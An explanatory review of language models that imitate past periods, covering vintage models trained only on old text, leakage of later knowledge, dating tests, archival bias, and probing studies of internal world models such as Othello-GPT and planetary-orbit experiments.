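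Confirming a fact is easier for a model than producing it, probably because confirming takes a single yes or no, while producing requires getting a whole string of tokens right. Writing a paragraph in the style of 1871 is harder still. But Davidson and colleagues treat questions of taste separately from facts, because nobody can measure the right answer objectively or trace the ability to particular training texts. Period prose involves both, since whether "pelisse" was in use is a fact, but whether a sentence has the rhythm of a fashion column is closer to taste.

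*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models remain weak at checking their own answers to reasoning problems, and that training them to solve problems better doesn't make them correspondingly better checkers. This need not contradict Chronologic. A model checking its own solution usually has nothing to compare it with, so it can repeat its original mistake. Chronologic provides the real passage for comparison. The same comparison helped the human experts in 2025, but a model writing about 1871 for a user has no such passage.

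The reverse training did work in that study, as models that learned to check their answers also became better at producing them. If this carried over to historical writing, practice at spotting imitations might help a model write better ones. The Chronologic team has a similar hope and suggests that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their drafts, more than from models kept ignorant of the present.

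### Too many thees and thous

The main fault the team sees in the newest models is that they exaggerate whatever distinguishes old prose from modern prose. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where no character of the time would have, and women are excessively pious.

Human writers have long done the same. In 1888 Archibald Ballantyne complained that William Morris had translated the *Odyssey* into "Wardour-Street Early English", after a London street known for its dealers in antique and imitation furniture. He called it "a perfectly modern article with a sham appearance of the real antique". The Chronologic team uses Ballantyne's term for the dialogue that models write.

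A language model can exaggerate a period voice in subtler ways than word choice. One of the false answers a model wrote to the question about the soul in the theosophical magazine begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and describes a state of rest called Devachan before reincarnation. The answer gets the doctrine right but reads like an encyclopedia entry about the magazine. A theosophist writing for other theosophists in 1903 had no need to say whose doctrine it was, and the real passage simply states what happens to the personality at death.

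Simulations of living people show a similar pattern, and there the size of the exaggeration can be measured. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models answer survey questions as people from different countries. For each question they measured how far each country's answers lay from the average of all the countries, and divided the result by the same figure for real respondents:

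preservation = difference between countries in the simulation / difference between countries in the real survey.

A value above 100% means that the model exaggerates national differences, which Chae and colleagues call caricature, and a value below 100% means that it flattens them. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, the values ranged from 184% to 501%. When it also gave a detailed personal profile, they fell to between 14% and 59%. The researchers acknowledge that the flattening may have occurred because they drew the profile details from the same list for every country.

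The caricature may also have a more mundane explanation than stereotyping. When the prompt specifies only a country, all 300 simulated respondents from that country receive the same instructions and may give nearly the same answer. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% do in another. A model that always gives the majority answer will have everyone in the first country agreeing and everyone in the second disagreeing. It will be right about the majority in both countries but will turn a 20-point difference into a 100-point one.

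Pious heroines could arise in the same way, if a model wrote the most typical heroine of 1850 every time.

The thees and thous need a different explanation, because by 1850 "thou" survived mainly in prayer, poetry, some dialects and the speech of Quakers. A model that overuses it may have learned from later historical fiction, which uses such words to signal the past. Or it may overproduce the features that best distinguish old text from new, much as guidance pushes an image model towards the gold pan and away from the tent. The frame in Chronologic gives the genre and author as well as the date, so a bare label is not the cause here.

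Two earlier criticisms of modern chatbots describe the opposite fault. Breen writes that a model playing Lincoln will add some old diction, but "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot". Grigorian and Yaghoobian borrow the term "costume drama" for the same combination of old style and contemporary assumptions. Both faults can occur in one passage, and the dating program might miss them. An archaic "thou" makes its estimate earlier and a phrase like "primary driver" makes it later, so a passage with both could be dated close to 1884 without resembling anything written that year. Date fidelity doesn't rule this out, because it compares whole passages.

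The team judged exaggeration by reading the answers and reports no counts. Overuse of "thou" would be easy to measure by comparing how often the word appears in generated dialogue and in novels of the same decade. Measuring exaggerated piety would need human readers, who would first have to agree on how devout a heroine of 1850 could be before she became a caricature.

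## Models trained only on old text

Asking GPT-5.4 to write as somebody in 1913 doesn't remove the effect of its training on text about 1914. If it answers in that role that a European war is likely, the answer may draw on the newspapers of 1913 or on later accounts of the war. Instructing models to stay in the past works badly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) reports that up to 20% of some models' answers had disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914", which nobody in 1914 had any reason to write.

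Fine-tuning a modern model on old prose makes it sound older but leaves facts from later periods in its weights. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on old text keep the periods more separate than fine-tuned models do.

A *vintage language model* is a language model pretrained only on text from before a chosen date. Economists build similar models for forecasting, because if a model has read about the crash of 2008, its ability to "predict" the crash from the news of 2007 is not evidence that it can forecast. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of Polish from before 1918, describes one family of these forecasting models, with a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024. For history, *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* offered models trained on books from 1760 to 1900 as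 early as 2021, but these were tools for analysing text and could not hold a conversation.

Two of the largest vintage models that can converse appeared in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, which was released in April. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the later TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. Both teams tried hard to keep later information out, but both found some in the finished model.

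### How later knowledge gets in

This *temporal leakage* can happen at every step of building a model, starting with the collection of texts. Builders can use only the texts that later generations chose to keep and scan. On the forum Hacker News, the writer Gwern asked which documents people had preserved and scanned because they "turned out to be on the right track towards relativity". Even if every text in a collection dates from 1913 or earlier, the selection could still favour ideas that were later accepted.

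The next step is to date the texts. Library catalogues can be misleading because the main date in a journal's record may be the year the series began. Luo and colleagues used such dates, so their filter let in later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. As a result, their model, TypewriterLM, answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a late volume of the journal of the House of Representatives, which goes back to 1789. New editions of old books cause a similar problem when they include a modern introduction or footnotes. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, the builders used a language model to sort the books by date. This saves labour, but what counts as old then depends partly on a modern model.

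Builders also have to convert old books into digital text. Conventional software garbles some words, transcribing a description of the people of the Emerald City in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* as "dressed in clothing of a l^^ely e^merald ^reen". Newer transcription models make fewer such errors, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. Builders therefore have to choose between noisy text and text that may contain modern information. The Talkie team is developing its own transcription system to avoid both problems.

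Talkie's filter was meant to remove later text from the training data by looking for short sequences of words that indicate a later date, but it missed some documents. When a user asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. It dated two of them, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935. Both passed in 1933, so the training data probably included few documents on the subject. Talkie can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

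A filter based on words works well for "television" but badly for a sentence such as "President Roosevelt has signed the bill", which could refer to Theodore Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909, or Franklin Roosevelt, president from 1933 to 1945.

Even the list of tokens can carry modern vocabulary into pretraining. If a builder takes the list from a modern model, "internet" may already be a token. Luo and colleagues avoided this by making a new list from their old texts. Builders can also start again from cleaner data. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and this version uses a different base trained without it.

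Teaching the model to converse is the hardest step to keep free of modern influence, because almost all examples of people chatting with a machine are recent. Levine and colleagues first made questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's replies and trained the model towards the ones Claude preferred. This raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, an earlier, smaller Talkie answered in "listicles", the numbered lists of web journalism.

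Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, accepting an answer for training only if every word in it came from a passage published before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Any numbers also had to appear in the passage. But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, and a modern model helped to choose which pairs of questions and answers to keep. The better version of their model, TypewriterLM, won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, which had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. The stricter rule seems to have weakened performance only slightly, but TypewriterLM is more than twice GPT-1900's size and might have won easily without the rule.

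### Talkie and its modern twin

To find out how training on old text affects performance, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The second model did better on average in standard tests. The two models were similar on language and simple arithmetic, and differed most on knowledge.

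Many of the questions put to Talkie concern things that did not exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from poor transcription and from the different subjects that old books cover. Their experiments support the first explanation. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventionally transcribed old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

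The style of the questions also matters. Luo and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept the scenes that would have made sense in any century and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Timeless scenes, modern prose | Rewritten in old prose |
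|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Talkie-1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Talkie was 15 points behind Qwen3-4B when the questions were in modern prose and less than 2 points behind when they were rewritten in old prose. Two of the vintage models improved significantly on the rewritten questions, so the rewriting can't simply have made them harder. A modern benchmark therefore underrates a vintage model both because its questions cover things that the model's training text could not include and because they are written in language that is rare in that text.

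### Measuring surprise

A simple way to check a cutoff is to ask about later events, but a model may know something and fail to produce it. *Surprisingness* avoids this by measuring how improbable the model finds a description of the event:

surprisingness = –Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and dividing by the length in bytes makes it comparable across models that split text into different tokens. Suppose a description is 60 bytes long, about 60 letters and spaces, and has 15 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/16, each contributes 4 bits, for a total of 60 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If one of the tokens is "television" and has a probability of only 1/65,536, that token contributes 16 bits instead. The total rises to 72 bits and the surprisingness to 1.2 bits per byte.

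Levine and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 5,000 descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The descriptions became more surprising to Talkie after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then surprisingness levelled off. If the measure recorded only whether an event was in the model's training text, it should have jumped in 1931 and stayed at that level. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s may explain part of the delay. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains some too, because describing a satellite launch in 1962 takes more new words than describing a treaty in 1932.

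Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They prompted each model with "What do you think about the following event", then measured how low a probability it assigned to the event's description and year.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff (bits per byte) | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
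| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (modern) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama's ratio looks the same as Talkie's, but its second figure comes from only 38 events after 2023. Comparing the models across the twentieth century is more useful. The vintage models' surprisingness rises around their cutoffs, while Llama's stays roughly flat, falling slightly. The later descriptions are evidently not harder for a model trained on text about the events. TimeCapsule has the smallest increase, perhaps because its surprisingness was already so high for the earlier events.

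The researchers then questioned each vintage model directly about 1,744 events, keeping only those that Gemini, a modern model, could describe and date. To pass the strict test, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed test required only the detail. The chat version of Talkie passed the strict test on 34.5% of events from before its cutoff and none from after it. TypewriterLM passed on 6.2% of events from before its own cutoff and 0.1% from after it, which is a single event. On the relaxed test, Talkie passed on 0.9% of later events (about nine) and TypewriterLM on 0.6% (about seven).

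These leaks are small, but the test probably misses others. Before its chat training, Talkie passed the strict test on only 2.9% of the earlier events. Most of the improvement after that training must come from learning how to answer questions, since the etiquette manuals it used don't cover eighteenth-century battles. Leaked facts could be just as hard to elicit. Luo and colleagues add that a model might pick up social values from after 1913, which no list of events would reveal.

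Assigning low probability to text about later events also does not show that a model can forecast. A model that had never read about politics would assign low probability to an account of the 1932 election too. One could test foresight by writing two versions of the same event, one true and one in which the other candidate wins, and checking whether the model gives the true one a higher probability. The wording would be nearly the same in both, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not affect the result.

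### What year is it?

The median year in Breen's 100 runs was about 1860, although Talkie has so little knowledge of events after 1930 that it might be expected to answer as if it were that year. Its answers to other questions also varied in the date they implied. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen reports that Talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover as president, which was correct in 1930. In another run it answered that the president was "Mr. Buchanan, and the person expected to succeed him is Mr. Lincoln", which would fit the winter of 1860–61.

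A 1930 cutoff excludes later text but keeps text from earlier years, so a model may name either Buchanan or Hoover as the current president. Training rewards it for predicting Buchanan in a newspaper from 1860 and Hoover in one from 1930. A person in 1930 might also have read old newspapers, but learned the date from calendars and other people. The model has no comparable way to learn which of its documents is the latest.

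How far back the typical document lies depends on how fast publishing grew. Suppose the amount of text in the collection grows at a steady rate *g* per year up to the cutoff. The share of text more than *a* years old is then e^(–*ga*), so half of it is older than

ln 2 / *g* years.

At a growth rate of 2%, the median document is 35 years old and dates from about 1895. At 1%, it is 69 years old and dates from about 1861. These rates are only illustrations, because Levine and colleagues have not published how much of their text comes from each year. Texts also differ in how often they mention the date.

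Breen also suggests that the base model has plenty of knowledge of the 1920s, but that conversational training makes the chat version more Victorian, because the manuals used in that training include *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859. One could test this by having the base model complete a sentence such as "The present year is" many times.

The style of the prompt can change which period the model's output resembles, within limits. When Breen wrote a request in an eighteenth-century style, the model produced rhymes in an eighteenth-century manner, and a more modern request produced something closer to the 1920s. Requests in the English of earlier centuries did not make the output sound much older, probably because the training data contained too little of that English.

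A builder who wants a model of one moment could train it on text from a single decade, as Breen suggests, but would have very little to use. TypewriterLM's collection averages about 2.5 billion tokens per decade, roughly a hundredth of what Talkie was trained on. Another option is to put the date at the top of every training document, so that a user can specify a year such as 1913. This would help the model tell the years apart, but how well would depend on the accuracy of the catalogue's dates.

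Talkie doesn't have a settled identity either. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked the model "Who are you?" while strengthening or weakening individual units in its network. Breen notes that historical people and professions are normal answers even without this interference, and that a striking answer doesn't confirm a stable identity.

### Whose past the models represent

Training a model only on text from before a clean cutoff removes hindsight, but still leaves out people who left no printed text. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using such models in behavioural science. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau objects that inferring a past society's beliefs from a model rests on fragile assumptions.

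Poibeau's ladder of claims, from texts to discourse to population, helps interpret an answer that critics got from Talkie. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, published on the Canadian website Active History, Polay, Farr and Jack asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie answered that it would not, and that Black and white people should be kept apart. The answer is decent evidence that writing like this existed before 1931, though a historian would cite the writing itself. It is weaker evidence about public debate, because Black newspapers of the time argued against segregation and one reply can't show how much weight they carry in the model. It is hardly evidence at all of what most people in 1930 believed.

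Polay and colleagues blame the choice of text. Talkie's builders used printed English that was easy to obtain, so white, male and elite writers probably dominate it. The builders have not released a list of their sources. Farr met Levine and Radford five months before the release and asked how they would deal with gaps in the collection, but by the critics' account they considered the question outside their scope. The critics also object to presenting the model as a chatbot "from 1930", because a casual user may take a bigoted reply as what everyone thought at the time. They consider a button marked "Show it anyway" a poor warning.

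Luo and colleagues published the composition of TypewriterLM's training data, which suggests how narrow such a collection can be. The records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are among its few sources of ordinary people's speech, taken down by shorthand writers. They make up 0.07% of the tokens. Breen's test of Talkie also suggests a narrow range of sources. When 70 copies of the model were asked about themselves, their answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman".

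Duvenaud, one of Talkie's builders, said in a podcast that 1930 was the latest cutoff with almost no legal difficulties. Willison quotes Levine promising to publish more about the collection of training texts and to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it. Levine and colleagues chose English because they could check texts in their own language, and they call adding other languages a high priority. They declined to train the bigotry out of the model because that would mean putting "their thumb on the scale".

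That last answer is a good one for research, because nobody could use a model that refuses to discuss segregation to study how newspapers defended it. But critics reply, correctly, that the choice of texts had already favored some views over others. A note under each answer saying whose writing the model learned from would help casual users without changing the model, and Polay and colleagues ask for something very similar.

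Their demand for a representative collection is harder to meet. They concede that the handwritten, multilingual and ephemeral sources such a collection would need do not exist in machine-readable form, so no builder could have used them in 2026. They also overstate what the builders claim about prediction, since Levine and colleagues call their measurement of surprise "an early attempt". Luo and colleagues have since made a similar measurement on Talkie with their own list of events.

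People who use these models mostly accept Poibeau's main point. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compares conversations with a 1930 model and a contemporary one. It warns against treating the 1930 model as a person sampled from a historical population and calls "meeting the past" a metaphor. Because the two models differed in more than their dates, it recommends Talkie and its twin for a closer comparison. Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview". Breen, who advised the Talkie team as a volunteer, thinks such models can't replace sources and that chatting with a simulated Lincoln is a dead end.

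Breen does think these models are useful for exploring the assumptions and authorities that a period's writers took for granted. That is a claim about discourse, which a historian can check against the period's books.

Another, more ambitious proposal of Breen's would use the legal and financial records of eighteenth-century France to build a thousand characters and have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen calls the result structured speculation, which seems right. An inventory can list a labourer's tools and debts, but the labourer's arguments would still come from a model trained on what literate people printed, including what they imagined labourers would say.

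The remaining disagreement is largely about presentation. *Introducing talkie* opens by inviting readers to imagine talking to someone from the past and presents the model as a simulation of that experience. Breen's year test is a good reason to be careful with this description, because the model may respond as if the year were 1860.

### Deriving general relativity from 1911

A model with no knowledge of the future could also show whether language models can discover something new. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and check whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

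By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity. He had also calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity, the theory he later completed, predicts about twice that, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse supported the larger figure. If a model were trained only on text written through 1911, its training data would contain only the smaller figure, so deriving the larger one from its own equations would be strong evidence of discovery.

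No existing vintage model can fairly test whether a model could arrive at general relativity from earlier text. TypewriterLM's cutoff is two years too late, and its training text includes some books published after the cutoff. Even one misdated encyclopedia could contain the answer. Talkie and TypewriterLM also learned almost entirely from English text, while Einstein wrote in German and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French and Italian. The questioner can also reveal part of the answer. For example, a physicist who suggests thinking about someone falling off a roof has already supplied one of Einstein's central ideas.

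No vintage model has been reported to derive general relativity. The GPT-1900 project comes closest to an attempt. Its builder trained a 3.29-billion-parameter model on text from before 1900, then on physics texts from the same period, and planned to finish with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.

Vintage models are still very limited, even on much easier tests. Levine and colleagues gave them a few examples of programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best one, Talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus, which required working out that decoding reverses encoding.

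*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that the obstacle is more basic. In its account, Einstein needed abduction, the invention of an explanation for a surprising result, as well as deduction from axioms and induction from many cases. He managed it by imagining physical experiences that no text described. This may be correct, but the history of one discovery can't establish what a model is unable to do. Plenty of text about falling bodies and accelerating trains existed in 1911, and nobody has yet shown that a capable model couldn't start from that text.

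Testing whether a vintage model can derive general relativity would require a much stronger model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If that model failed to derive the theory, the failure might only be due to its limited size and the transcription errors in its training text. The models most likely to succeed have all been trained on text that includes Einstein's work.

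## Tests for world models inside language models

A model trained on Einstein's work may state general relativity without being able to derive it, and its answer would look the same if it could. Similarly, a model that correctly dates California's statehood to 1850 may have an ordered timeline inside it, or may only have memorised a sentence. Researchers have three main ways to investigate this, and the first two use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes a text.

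One test for a world model is to train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts a quantity, such as a date, from the language model's activations. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it. Similarly, people can often guess the decade of a letter from its paper, even though the paper didn't affect what the writer said.

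An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. Researchers change some of the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes to match. If altering an internal date changes the answer in the right way, the model was using that date, at least for that question. The model may also hold the same information in several places. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) therefore checks what one part of the activations contains, what remains readable without it, and how shifting that part changes the output.

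A *coherence test* uses only the model's behaviour to check whether its answers to many questions could all be true of a single world. A successful probe shows only that someone can decode the state of the world from the network, which is a world model in the weak sense. Showing that the network has one in the strong sense also requires evidence from interventions and coherence tests.

### Othello-GPT

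The board game Othello is a convenient test because its world is completely known. The board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that contained no description of the board, the colours or the rule that each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs.

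After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on only 1.7%, against about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes work if they classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as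 black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong description of the board.

For the intervention, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the model continue and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so memorization of similar games can't explain the result.

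In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello games and found that all learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy. These results are strong evidence that predicting the next token can produce an internal model of a world. But when Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model on about 140,000 championship games, its top choice of move was illegal 5.2% of the time and the best probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares.

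### Reading dates from a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) applied probes to Llama 2, a family of general language models from Meta. They gave the models names of places, people and works, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe:

predicted date = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, up to 8,192 of them, and the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For places, the probe predicted latitude and longitude instead of a date. *R*² measures the fit, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average date. In the largest model, *R*² was 0.91 for places around the world.

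The table gives the results for dates in that model. For each item, the ranking error is the share of items whose predicted dates are closer to that item's true date than its own predicted date is. Perfect predictions would score 0 and random ones 0.5.

| Dataset | Items | *R*² | Ranking error | Ranking error with a whole period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (a century) |
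| Songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (a decade) |
| *New York Times* headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (a year) |

For the last column, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any examples from one century and then tested them on that century. They wanted to check whether the model has a timeline or only separate labels such as "eighteenth century". With only labels, a probe could still learn from its training examples that this one means about 1750. The error hardly rose when they left out a century, whereas for places it more than doubled when they left out a whole country. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully rule out labels, since a model could have overlapping ones that don't follow century boundaries. A person from the eighteenth century may also share enough features with people from the seventeenth and nineteenth for the probe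 to put them in between.

An *R*² of 0.835 also leaves room for large errors. The dataset has at most 350 people per decade, so its dates must spread over at least 1,070 years. With that spread, the probe's root-mean-square error must be at least about 125 years, though a few ancient figures with very large errors could account for much of this. Still, the probe may not be able to tell whether somebody died before or after the gold rush, even if it easily separates Dante from Carl Sagan.

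Some of the information probably comes from the names themselves, since "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval. But the fit improved through the first half of the network's layers and was better in larger models, so the models must add information that the names don't contain.

Gurnee and Tegmark state that a model may not use a date even when the date can be read from its activations. To look for evidence that a model does use dates, they found a single neuron in a smaller Llama model whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron at different values, the model's prediction of the decade changed for all three works they tried. Setting it to zero harmed predictions mostly in passages about albums and singles. The neuron may therefore have more to do with writing about pop music than with time in general, although many of the test articles were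 about entertainment anyway.

### Taxi directions and incoherent maps

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures of whether a model's separate pieces of knowledge fit together, which neither probes nor single interventions show. A counter on a row of five squares can illustrate them. It starts on square 1 and can move left, move right or stay, but it can't leave the row. A model is trained only on lists of moves and learns to continue them.

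The *compression* test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same place. For example, if a counter starts on square 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both put it on square 2, so the same continuations are legal after both.

The *distinction* test uses lists of moves that lead to different squares. After "right" the counter is on square 2, and after "right, right" it is on square 3. Any one move is legal from both squares, so looking only at the next move can't distinguish them, but three moves to the right are legal only from square 2. Four continuations of up to four moves separate the squares in this way: three rights in a row, and the three versions with a "stay" somewhere before the last right. A model that gets two of these four differences right has a recall of 50%. If it also wrongly rejects "left" from square 3, only two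 of the three differences it makes are real, so its precision is 67%.

An older test checks only whether the model's top choice for the next move is legal. In this example, a program that always chose "stay" would pass every time without tracking the counter's position. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a game like Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. A player who picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

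The researchers then took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and trained models on the turn-by-turn directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes. For the last column of the table, they forced a random legal turn 10% of the time to simulate detours.

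| Training routes | Top choice legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

A probe of the first model identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the model rarely treated two routes to the same intersection alike.

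The third model is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues drew their map of impossible streets and flyovers from its directions. Occasional errors can't explain the map, since adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a much more realistic one. But this was also the model that handled detours, producing valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were forced.

The compression score may also make this model look worse than it is. A pair of routes scores zero if the model accepts even one continuation after one route but not after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, so a small difference near that threshold can reduce the pair's score to zero.

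Large language models showed a similar gap on logic puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that gave exactly the right set of next steps after every possible sequence would have recovered the whole structure. Near-perfect accuracy on a sample doesn't guarantee this, because different states often allow the same next step and the errors may lie in situations the sample leaves out. In a historical example, GPT-4.1 made mistakes in ordering events that it had dated correctly.

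### Orbits without Newton's law

A model with a good grasp of a world should also be able to use that knowledge in new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *inductive bias probe* to test this, using the model's outputs rather than its activations. In the row of squares, a researcher would give each square a random label of 0 or 1, and each list of moves would take the label of the square it ends on. The researcher would train the model further on a few labelled lists, ask it to label new ones, and repeat this many times with fresh labels. If the model generalises by square, "right" and "right, right, left" will always get the same label.

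A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always made legal moves on a row of five squares. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 for treating lists of moves alike when they led to the same square, and 0.68 for telling lists apart when they led to different squares. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The study's main example is planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and its predictions of their positions had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

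*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The predicted forces were poor, even though the researchers had supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. When a program searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part.

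The individual formulas mean little, since such a program will return a formula for any set of predictions. But the same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method works.

Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. This suggests that the models had recovered only "enough of" the board to predict moves, which was all their original training had rewarded.

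Transformers may still be able to learn a coherent model of planetary motion despite the orbit result, and that model need not be Newton's. Kepler predicted orbits accurately from the geometry of ellipses, decades before there was a law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so at the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86, too imprecise for a law that depends on distance.

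Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the model more stable. The model then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The model that had learned ellipses made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

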